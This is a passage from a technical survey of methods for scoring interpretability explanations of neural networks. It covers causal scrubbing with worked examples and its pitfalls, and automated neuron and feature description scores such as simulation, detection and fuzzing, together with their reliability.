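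The method needs the heuristic as a graph, whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables feed into which. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, that the graph need not solve the task perfectly. Where it gives a wrong answer, the network should be wrong too.

### The procedure, worked on the three-bit network

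1. Draw the network as a graph as well, and align each node of the heuristic with a node of the network. The whole input counts as one node. Every arrow in the heuristic must have a counterpart in the network.
2. Pick a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring.
3. Start at the output and consider each part that feeds into it. If a variable is aligned with the part, pick another input on which that variable has the same value as on the reference. If the heuristic treats the part as irrelevant, pick any input.
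4. Take the activation of an irrelevant part directly from the input picked for it. For an aligned part, repeat step 3 on whatever feeds into it, with the newly picked input as the reference, until you reach the network's inputs.
5. Compute the output from the replacements and compare it with the correct answer kept in step 2.
6. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss.

Each replacement is an activation the part produces on a real input, rather than a zero or an average. By convention, all the irrelevant parts feeding into one node take their activations from the same random input.

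Suppose the correct answer is 1 only when all three bits are 1, so the three-bit network is always right, and the loss is the error rate. According to Rule C, h holds the value of a AND b. Let the reference be 1 1 1, whose correct answer is 1. The value of a AND b is also 1 on the input 1 1 0, so Rule C allows the experimenter to take h from that input, where h is 0.

The network's output also has a direct connection to the input. Rule C's last step uses only c from this connection, so the experimenter may fill it from any input with c = 1, such as 0 0 1. But the connection carries the value of a, which is 0 on 0 0 1. The scrubbed network therefore computes 0 AND 0 and gives the wrong answer.

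Over all permitted replacements for the reference 1 1 1, h and a are each 1 half the time, so the output is wrong with probability 3/4. For the reference 1 1 0, the same replacements produce a wrong 1 with probability 1/4. For each of the other six references, h comes from six inputs, of which only 0 1 1 has h = 1, and a is again 1 half the time, so the output is wrong with probability 1/12. The average over the eight references is (3/4 + 1/4 + 6/12) / 8 = 6/32.

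To turn this into a score, the experimenter compares it with two other losses:

loss recovered = (random-baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (random-baseline loss − original loss)

For the random baseline, the experimenter shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. The network answers 1 on one input in eight, and one correct answer in eight is 1, so after shuffling the two differ with probability 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/32. The original loss is 0, so Rule C recovers (7/32 − 6/32) / (7/32) = 1/7.

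| Heuristic | Scrubbed error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A (always 0) | 7/32 | 0 |
| Rule B (a AND c) | 4/32 | 3/7 |
| Rule C, with a AND b in h | 6/32 | 1/7 |
| Rule D, with b AND c in h | 0 | 1 |

Rule D recovers all of the loss because the replacements it permits never change h or a. Rules A and B have no internal steps, so the experimenter can exchange only whole answers. Rule A treats all inputs as equivalent, which amounts to shuffling the answers. Rule C gives the right answer on every input, unlike Rule B, but scores lower because it also makes a false claim about h.

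Rule C's kappa under swaps was also 1/7, but this match is specific to the example. Both scores compare errors with those expected by chance, yet the errors come from different experiments. If the experimenter replaced only h and left the direct connection alone, the scrubbed error would be 1/6 and Rule C would recover 5/21, or 24%.

### Reading the percentage

At 0%, the scrubbed network does no better than if its answers were shuffled among its inputs. At 100%, its average loss equals the original network's, which may itself be high. The score is negative if the replacements raise the loss more than shuffling does, and it exceeds 100% if they lower the loss below the original network's. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* therefore warns that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction, and calls it an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

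If a heuristic implies that no two inputs are equivalent and no part of the network is irrelevant, it permits no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. This can also happen by accident when a variable takes a different value on every input, as a precise measurement might, because each activation can then only replace itself. One remedy is to write a formula that predicts the activation, split the activation into the prediction and a remainder, and exchange the remainder freely between inputs. If the formula is wrong, the remainder still contains useful information, so exchanging it raises the scrubbed loss.

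### Induction in a small language model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head selects earlier positions in a text by matching queries with keys, as described in the section on shifted inputs, and copies information, called the value, from those positions.

Two heads in the second layer seemed to continue repeated phrases, a behaviour researchers call induction. The model reads "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "urs" and predicts "ley".

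The usual account of how this works is that the query depends only on the current token, the value depends only on the token to be copied, and the key comes from a first-layer head that copies each token's identity to the next position. On this account, the first "ley" carries a record of the "urs" before it.

The team tested this account on texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to predict the next token well. They ran everything the account treats as irrelevant on a second, unrelated text. As a baseline, they ran the induction heads entirely on the second text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are shares of that 0.053 increase, first when the team scrubbed one part of the account at a time and then when they scrubbed all the parts together.

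| Heuristic | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treats three of those heads as looking only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
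| 5. Adds some exceptions for the head that copies the previous token | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The usual account looks tolerable when each part is scrubbed alone but poor when all three are scrubbed in the same run, which is the main argument for making all the replacements at once. The 35% figure did not surprise the people who proposed the account. When the team asked some of them to guess it, their answers were roughly right.

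The third refinement has the highest score but makes weaker claims than the fourth, since it leaves four heads running normally without describing what they do. The team disliked this vagueness and accepted a score five points lower for a more specific description. Whether that was a good choice depends on how the description will be used. Comparing heuristics by score alone encourages people to make them vaguer.

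The scores also depend heavily on the baseline, the loss that counts as 0% recovered, so readers need to know it to interpret them. The baseline here was 0.213, the loss when the induction heads run on another text. This is far lower than shuffled answers would give, because the rest of the model keeps working. If shuffling had produced a loss of 5, say, and the team had used that as the baseline, the usual account would have recovered over 99% instead of 35%.

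### The bracket classifier

The second application was a transformer with three layers of two heads each, trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On random strings it was right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. Earlier work had suggested that it checks whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and whether the nesting depth, counted from right to left, never drops below zero. Two heads seemed to pass on the result of the first check and a third head the result of the second.

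The table shows how the scores changed as the team altered the description. The last two rows give the scores that two trivial predictors would get. The constant guess assigns every string a 26% probability of being balanced, the share of balanced strings in the data. Its percentage can be calculated from the other losses.

| What the heuristic specifies | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
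|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count check, one the depth check | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first parenthesis opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The second row, plus the depth check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate measure of depth | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
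| The additions in rows three and five combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first two rows show that a slightly wrong description can still score well. Strings that start with a closing parenthesis are always unbalanced, and the count heads detect them separately. The first version left out this separate check and still recovered 88% of the loss. Without the second version for comparison, nobody would have known from the score that something was missing.

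Adding detail to a description lowers the score if the detail is imperfect, because each added claim permits more replacements. The final version mixes activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. This mixing affects the position-by-position depth check most, because its head responds to a failure at any position. A single unsuitable replacement among 40 can therefore make the network reject a balanced string. In the fourth row, the loss on balanced strings reached 3.61.

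The same study also includes a control worth copying. The more detailed account of the count heads relied on one first-layer head. When the team replaced that head's output at random as well, the score fell from 88% to 84%, so the claim about that head accounts for only four of the 88 points.

The team reported the comparison with a constant guess only after publication, in a comment that also apologised for leaving it out. The final heuristic's loss of 1.22 is more than twice the constant guess's 0.573. (The comment gives the heuristic's score as both 80% and 72%, but only 72% fits the published losses.) On the loss-recovered scale, the constant guess would also have beaten the 84% version and come within about a percentage point of two others.

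The team still considered the result meaningful. The network is extremely confident, and scrubbing preserves this confidence, so each wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a cautious one would. They expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess after a simple linear adjustment to its log-probabilities, but did not report trying this. One reader replied that the team should not expect anyone else to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

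The accuracies give the team some support, because they show that the scrubbed network keeps some information about which strings are balanced. It was right on 82% of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. With the error rate as the loss, as in the three-bit example, the final heuristic would have recovered about 54% and the constant guess about 33%. Changing the loss therefore reverses the order of the two scores, which is a good reason to report a constant guess next to any loss-recovered score and to try more than one loss.

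When the team split this network's input at each position into several terms and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the heuristic now made more claims, which would normally lower the score. Mixing the terms diluted signs of imbalance that would have stayed intact if all the terms had come from one string. The team regarded the improvement as unjustified, since the same heuristic also permits drawing all the terms from one string, which gives the lower score.

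### Wrong heuristics that recover everything

The average loss can stay the same while the errors move to other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues, tested the method on small hand-built programs whose workings were known.

In one test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scrubbed it using descriptions with each of the 24 possible orders. The method correctly gave higher losses to descriptions that got more of the steps wrong, but not to those that differed only by a harmless swap of two terms.

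The share of loss recovered failed to expose a false heuristic for a program that adds up a list of numbers and then adds 2 by mistake. The last number is always −1 or 1. Under the false heuristic, this number is irrelevant, so the experimenter replaces it at random with −1 or 1. Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the answer is still off by 2. A quarter of the time, 1 becomes −1 and the answer is exactly right. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the answer is off by 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the false heuristic recovers 100% of the loss.

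Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. In their other example, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits. The program always returns the first bit, but according to the heuristic it returns the second. Here too the scrubbed loss equals the original loss, which they count as full recovery. But shuffled answers have the same loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

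Cancellation can occur only if the network makes mistakes. The three-bit network does if the right answer is a AND c, as in the section on held-out inputs. It is then wrong only on 1 0 1, so its error rate is 1/8. Rule B treats 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 as equivalent, so the experimenter swaps them half the time. The output is then wrong half the time on each of these two inputs, and the error rate is still 1/8. Rule B therefore recovers 100% of the loss, although it misdescribes the network on the one input the network gets wrong.

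A false heuristic can even make a network look better than it is. An appendix to the causal scrubbing write-up describes a model that has to guess the last bit of a scrambled number. A right guess gains 2 points on easy rounds and 10 on hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point on easy rounds and 20 on hard ones. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model cannot predict the bit, so it guesses on easy rounds and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, which scores 0.25 points a round on average.

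Suppose the heuristic is that the model knows the answer on hard rounds. It then treats a hard round whose answer is 1 as equivalent to an easy round on which the model guesses 1. Half the time, scrubbing replaces "I don't know" with a correct guess, and the average score rises to about 2.6 points. With shuffled answers as the baseline, this heuristic recovers about 270%, and a score that far above 100% is as much a warning that the heuristic misdescribes the model as a low score would be.

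The second kind of failure that Scheurer and colleagues describe involves heuristics with the same input–output behaviour. Rule C, written as a single step that maps three bits to an answer, recovers all of the loss, because this form tests only whether the network computes some function with those outputs. Rule D written in the same way would get the same score. A heuristic with one node labelled "sort the list" likewise passes whether the network uses quicksort, mergesort or neither. Readers tend to assume that the test has confirmed the obvious algorithm.

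### Repairs

The second failure is easily fixed by using a finer graph. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one reply points out that if the heuristic spells out quicksort's steps in separate nodes and the network uses mergesort, the scrubbed network will do badly. Similarly, in the table for the three-bit network, Rule C falls from full recovery to 1/7 once a AND b has its own node. Scrubbing doesn't test the steps inside a single node, so the graph has to be as detailed as the claim being tested.

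To detect cancellation, Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. In the addition example, half the replacements raise or lower the error by 2, so the average absolute change is 1 even though the average error stays the same. With Rule B, the error probability falls from 1 to 1/2 on input 1 0 1 and rises from 0 to 1/2 on input 1 1 1.

Several readers wanted to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's, rather than comparing both with the correct answers. They suggested using the KL divergence for networks that output probabilities. Rule B recovers 3/7 of the loss, instead of all of it, when the three-bit network's own answers are the standard.

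Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the method, objected that this would force a heuristic to explain noise. If one part of a network randomly disturbs another, a description that ignores the disturbance gets a poor KL score, even though knowing about the disturbance may not help predict how the network will perform elsewhere. A reader replied that a mechanism with no average effect on familiar inputs can determine the outcome on new ones. For example, an exception the network stored during training might cause serious failures on some inputs even if it was harmless on those tested before.

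Shlegeris wants to explain why a network performs well, so he treats its average loss as the thing to explain, while his critics want fidelity to the network's own outputs. Even matching those outputs doesn't guarantee that a heuristic includes all of the network's mechanisms. As one of the method's authors noted, a heuristic can omit two mechanisms that cancel each other and score no worse by either standard.

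Shlegeris suggested another repair, which is to search for the most damaging set of replacements a heuristic permits instead of choosing one at random. For Rule B, with a AND c as the right answer, an experimenter could always substitute 1 0 1 for 1 1 1 and never the reverse. This would raise the error rate to 2/8 and lower the share recovered to 1/3. One of the pitfalls study's authors agreed that a worst-case test would catch their examples, but expected its score to be less informative about how wrong a heuristic is.

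The appendix proposes a related contest in which an opponent adds details to the heuristic. If the score changes a lot, the original version left out something important. This would detect the false claim about the guessing game, since an opponent could add the distinction between easy and hard rounds, but it would miss Rule B in the example above, because the error rate is 1/8 whether or not the two inputs count as equivalent. The team also had no general way to combine two descriptions that divide the network in incompatible ways.

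### Scrubbing and interchange interventions compared

Both methods insert activations from one input into a run on another and measure only the final output. They differ in which swaps they make and in what they compare the result with. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method accepts some heuristics that the other rejects.

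| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Which activations the experimenter exchanges | Any value of an aligned part | Only values that the heuristic treats as equivalent |
| Parts outside the alignment | Continue from the base run | Come from random inputs |
| Standard of comparison | The heuristic's output after the same swap | The network's original performance |
| Usual score | Share of matching outputs | Loss recovered, from averages |

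Causal scrubbing never tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. For Rule D, every exchange replaces a 0 with a 0 or a 1 with a 1, so the output never changes. An interchange test of the same rule includes the 12 swaps that change the output, and Rule D predicts each change.

The heuristic's own answers affect the scrubbing score only by determining which inputs are equivalent. A rule that follows Rule D's steps and then gives the opposite answer disagrees with the three-bit network on all eight inputs, and its interchange-intervention accuracy is 0 out of 64. But it groups the inputs exactly as Rule D does, so causal scrubbing allows the same replacements and its score is 100%. Measuring plain agreement first rules out such cases and takes very little compute.

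A reader of the original post asked whether experimenters could add replacements that should change the network's behaviour. The reply was that such replacements might push the network into states it never normally enters, so that even a correct heuristic could fail. Interchange interventions carry this risk. In Geiger and colleagues' toy network, for example, a swap combined the values 0.45 and 0.55. Scrubbing reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a run that draws on 51 inputs can also produce a combination that no real string would.

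Scrubbing is stricter in other respects. It randomises whatever the heuristic omits, which tests whether the listed parts are enough. It can also separate two uses of the same activation. If one unit feeds two later units, an interchange intervention gives both the same new value, while scrubbing can give each a value from a different input, as though the network contained two copies of the first unit. Jenner and colleagues call this step treeification, because it turns the network's graph into a tree with a separate branch for every path from input to output.

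Separate branches make it possible to detect when a heuristic leaves out how two paths interact. They also make the test require a lot of computation, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the heuristic.

Neither method can test a heuristic's internal steps when the network's output is constant. If a network outputs 0 for every input, no replacement can change its output, and any heuristic that also outputs 0 passes, whatever its internal steps. Jenner and colleagues describe stricter definitions that also compare intermediate values, but these require a way to translate activations into the heuristic's terms.

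### What became of the method

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. If the explanations had scored 95%, he would have been inclined to call them basically correct. He was unsure whether explanations with lower scores were missing minor details or were too incomplete to be useful. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail.

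In a later retrospective, he still thought loss recovered was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, but he had come to doubt that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation for a network of realistic size. He said the scrubbing results had helped convince Redwood Research to abandon interpretability work. He also said that others had done little to follow up on causal scrubbing, though a reply listed some follow-up work. Causal scrubbing inspired ACDC, a program that searches for the components responsible for a behaviour, according to its designers.

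Published uses of causal scrubbing from 2025 and 2026 seem to be rare. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* presents a tool that can check proposed circuits with causal scrubbing or other interventions. The paper is recent, since it includes a comparison with the 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, but its numerical results come only from activation patching, a simpler procedure that copies activations between runs.

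## Scoring a text description by the activations it predicts

The most direct way to score a description such as "h fires when a and b are 1" is to have a simulator predict the unit's activation from it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also used GPT-4 as the simulator, to predict activations from those descriptions.

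### The procedure and its formula

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Show a language model, called the explainer, some passages on which the unit was highly active, together with the activations. Ask it for a short description.
3. Choose other passages for the test.
4. Give the simulator the description and the test passages, but not the activations. The simulator predicts the activation on every token.
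5. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations.

If h_i is the real activation on token i, s_i is the prediction, and h̄ and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ (h_i − h̄)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (h_i − h̄)² × Σ (s_i − s̄)² )

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are no better than guesses. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the simulator can predict values from 0 to 10 whatever the unit's real range is.

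For the three-bit network, each input can stand for one token. A simulator that applies "h fires when a and b are 1" literally predicts 1 on 1 1 0 and 1 1 1, while h is actually 1 on 0 1 1 and 1 1 1. The predicted and actual activations both average 1/4. The sum in the numerator is 1/2 and each sum in the denominator is 3/2, so the score is 1/3.

If the test includes only the four inputs with a = b, the sample no longer contains 0 1 1, where h fires but the sentence wrongly implies that it doesn't. The numerator is still 1/2, but the sums in the denominator are now 3/4 and 1, so the score rises to about 0.58. The network and the sentence haven't changed, so a correlation means little unless the report also lists the inputs used to compute it.

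Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on intervention. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, converted to the neuron's scale, and measures how much the network's output changes. The experimenter then repeats the test with the neuron's average activation for comparison.

ablation score = 1 − (average change with predicted activations) / (average change with the average activation)

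The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that treats both distributions alike and is always finite. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, call this score the paper's gold standard. Because it takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

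The two scores can differ greatly on a single unit. In the table below, the ablation scores are the same whether the test uses all eight inputs or only the four with a = b.

| Description of h | Correlation, all eight inputs | Correlation, inputs with a = b | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fires when b and c are 1" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Fires when a and b are 1" | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0 |
| "Fires when a, b and c are all 1" | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

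The activations predicted from the second description make the network output 1 on the input 1 1 0, where it should output 0. Setting h to its average of 1/4 makes the network output 0 on the input 1 1 1, where it should output 1. Each replacement causes one error, so the description does no better than a constant and its ablation score is 0.

The third description wrongly predicts that h does not fire on 0 1 1. Its ablation score is still perfect, because a is 0 on that input and the network outputs 0 whatever h is. Ablation scoring therefore misses errors about a unit's activation that have no effect on the output. If a unit never affects the output, the formula divides zero by zero.

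### The original scores

OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

Even these results came from a favourable choice of text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore tested many descriptions on a mixture of the neuron's most activating passages and random ones, known as top-and-random sampling. In layer 10, the average score on such mixtures was 0.147. Scores were generally lower in later layers and much lower for larger networks.

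Bills and colleagues also considered whether the explainer might be passing information to the simulator in a form people could not understand. Human judges who compared descriptions preferred those with higher scores. This is some evidence that high-scoring descriptions are readable, though a readable description can still be wrong.

### Detection and fuzzing

A lot of later work applies the procedure to features instead of neurons. A feature is one entry in the kind of dictionary described in the section on shifted inputs. Researchers usually learn the dictionary by training a small network called a sparse autoencoder. One autoencoder can have millions of features, so using a simulator to predict each feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute.

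*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed several tests that take less compute than simulation. Detection and fuzzing are the most similar to simulation.

| Method | What the simulator reads | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and some passages | How strongly does the unit fire on each token? |
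| Detection | A description and a mixture of activating and non-activating passages | Does this passage activate the unit? |
| Fuzzing | A description and passages with some tokens marked | Are the marked tokens the ones that activate the unit? |

EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, justifies yes-or-no answers by pointing out that a typical feature activates on fewer than 0.01% of passages, so a description that predicts whether the feature fires captures most of the variation in its activation. The group estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300 using an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

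For h, detection would mean predicting whether each input turns the unit on. Given the description "h fires when a and b are 1", a simulator that applies it literally is right on one of the two active inputs and five of the six inactive ones. If the two groups count equally, the score is (1/2 + 5/6)/2, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Detection doesn't require the simulator to identify the token that activated the unit, so a description can score well by capturing only the general subject of a passage. Fuzzing does test the token, and of the scores that take less compute than simulation, it correlates best with simulation. But a description can score well on fuzzing even if it leaves out the context the unit depends on. For example, if a unit fires on "stop" only after "don't", and its description is "the word 'stop'", the simulator will label "don't stop" as correct when "stop"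 is marked, and label passages as incorrect when another word is marked.

Detection can catch the error if its non-activating passages include phrases such as "bus stop". Random passages will rarely include the word unless it is common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests, because a description that scores high on fuzzing and lower on detection probably names the right token but misses the context.

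### Checking the descriptions that scored well

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions in the OpenAI data can be trusted. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 of them at random.

They read each description as a prediction that the neuron has a positive activation on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To find things that the description covers but that don't activate the neuron, they had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To find things that activate the neuron but that the description doesn't cover, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description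 covered them. They also checked the sentences by hand and excluded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

On average, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of the strings that made the neurons fire. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F-score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with neurons at random, so the descriptions did contain information about their neurons.

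Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between the F-score and the original score was −0.1. All the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow can hide a relationship that exists across a wider range of scores. Still, among these descriptions, a score of 0.95 was no reason to prefer one over another that scored 0.85.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages: the five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the description fits them perfectly. The error shows only if at least one random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise the description gets a perfect score, although half of what it covers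 is wrong.

Part of the gap between the two evaluations arises because they tested different claims. OpenAI had said only that descriptions scoring 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A description of what activates a neuron strongly will miss many weak activations, which lowers its recall. This doesn't explain the low precision, because a neuron that doesn't activate on "Thursday" fails to detect days of the week whether we count all activations or only strong ones.

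Their second test used interventions and covered a wider set of neurons than the 300. They collected about 80,000 descriptions that mention numbers, verbs, times or places, and wrote tasks that depend on these concepts, such as naming the capital of a country or converting miles to kilometres. They then ran interchange interventions on chosen neurons and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

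On most tasks, neurons chosen by their description scores did about as well as neurons chosen at random, and only the descriptions about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts did far better than either, so the layers contained useful neurons that the descriptions missed. Even so, hundreds of neurons had to be swapped together to change the model's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough. The test is therefore weak evidence against any one description, since a neuron can respond to exactly the right concept and still contribute too little to change an answer on its own.

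### Scores that miss an over-broad or over-narrow description

Making a correct description broader or narrower should lower its score. Recall and precision don't always do this. For h, the description "fires when b is 1" is too broad, but its recall is 1, the same as the correct description's. "Fires when all three inputs are 1" is too narrow, but its precision is 1. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that both activate h and fit the description by the number that do either. It is 1 for the correct description and 1/2 for each of the other two.

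Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 metrics. They used units whose correct description they knew or could approximate, such as the final units of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. Labels marked the inputs that each description covered. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of these labels at random, as though the description were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones. They counted how often each change lowered the metric's score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

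The table shows the share of real units on which the score fell as it should, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

| Metric | Half of the labels missing | As many false labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

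AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% in both tests, on these real units and on simulated ideal ones. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F-score, IoU and AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, which makes it riskier than the others.

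The same correlation formula passes on a uniform sample but fails on the top-and-random sample that Bills and colleagues used. Half of such a sample is strong activations, so the score behaves somewhat like recall and tends to miss false alarms. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found when they checked the high-scoring descriptions. Asking human raters whether a unit's most activating inputs fit its description is worse still, because it measures only recall.

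In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each metric ranked correct pairs of unit and description above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. The top-and-random samples contained only 50 inputs, so some of this drop may come from their small size.

These results are a problem for detection, because a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages measures balanced accuracy, or AUC if the simulator gives probabilities, and both failed the extra-labels test. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000 and its description covers those passages and an equal number of others. The simulator is then right on every active passage and wrong on only one inactive passage in 9,999, so its balanced accuracy is 99.995%. But half of the passages the description covers don't activate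 the feature, so its F-score is only 2/3.

Correlation on a uniform sample avoids the problem in principle, but an experimenter would need about 10,000 passages to expect even one activation of such a feature. A more efficient method is to look for errors where they are likely, as Huang and colleagues did, by collecting some passages that fit the description and others that activate the unit. Passages written to fit the description are not enough alone, because the unit may also activate on text the description doesn't cover. The experimenter can then weight each group by its frequency in ordinary text before computing the score.

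### Repeating the measurement

Even a sound metric is of little use if its value changes whenever someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change. They described and scored between 100 and 267 features per condition from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the procedure at a time:

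- the body of text, with four sources ranging from general web text to computer code
- the random draw of activating examples, with five draws of 10 passages from each feature's top 100
- the explainer, with two language models of similar ability
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, which compares real differences between features with variation in the score of a single feature:

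reliability = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Reliability is 0.75 if the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance between repeated tests of one feature is 0.01. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
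|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation's reliability under new draws is indistinguishable from zero or slightly below it. An estimate can be negative when one feature's scores differ from each other as much as the scores of different features do. Almost none of the ten best features after one draw would be in the top ten after the next. Detection was the most stable method overall. It was reliable when the explainer or wording changed, but unreliable under new draws, where it did worse than fuzzing. Fuzzing was poor in every row, and its sensitivity to paraphrase is particularly concerning because a paraphrase should leave the meaning unchanged.

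Simulation and detection scores were fairly stable when the description was reworded but the test passages stayed the same, so we can't conclude that simulators give random answers. Each new draw of examples also produced a new description, so the first row combines instability in what the explainer writes with instability in how the test scores it. The descriptions of a feature remained similar by automatic measures of meaning, but those measures would probably also rate "the year 2000" and "the years 2000 and 2001" as similar, so this is only weak evidence that the test causes the instability.

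Small samples must account for some of the noise. Detection used at most ten activating and ten random passages per feature, so a detection score near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The simulation results also need caution, because the published prompt specifies one number per passage, although the paper describes predictions for every token.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three designs of sparse autoencoder, since researchers often use these scores to argue that one design is more interpretable than another. For every metric and both models, choices in the testing procedure together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the body of text accounted for 50%. Which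 design scored better also depended on the metric. The largest difference between designs in simulation scores on Pythia, 0.44 standard deviations, almost disappeared in fuzzing.

Redrawing affects average scores less than the scores of individual features, because much of the noise cancels out over a few hundred features. The choice of text can also change the average. On Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four sources. A feature may respond to web text and not to code, in which case its scores should differ, but this is unlikely to explain why scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

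The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with several draws before interpreting any difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a reliability of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top-ranked features of at least twice that expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the text, the number and selection of examples, the number of draws and the explainer. Researchers should also report the simulator, since the study used the same scoring model throughout.

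### Three reasons for a low score

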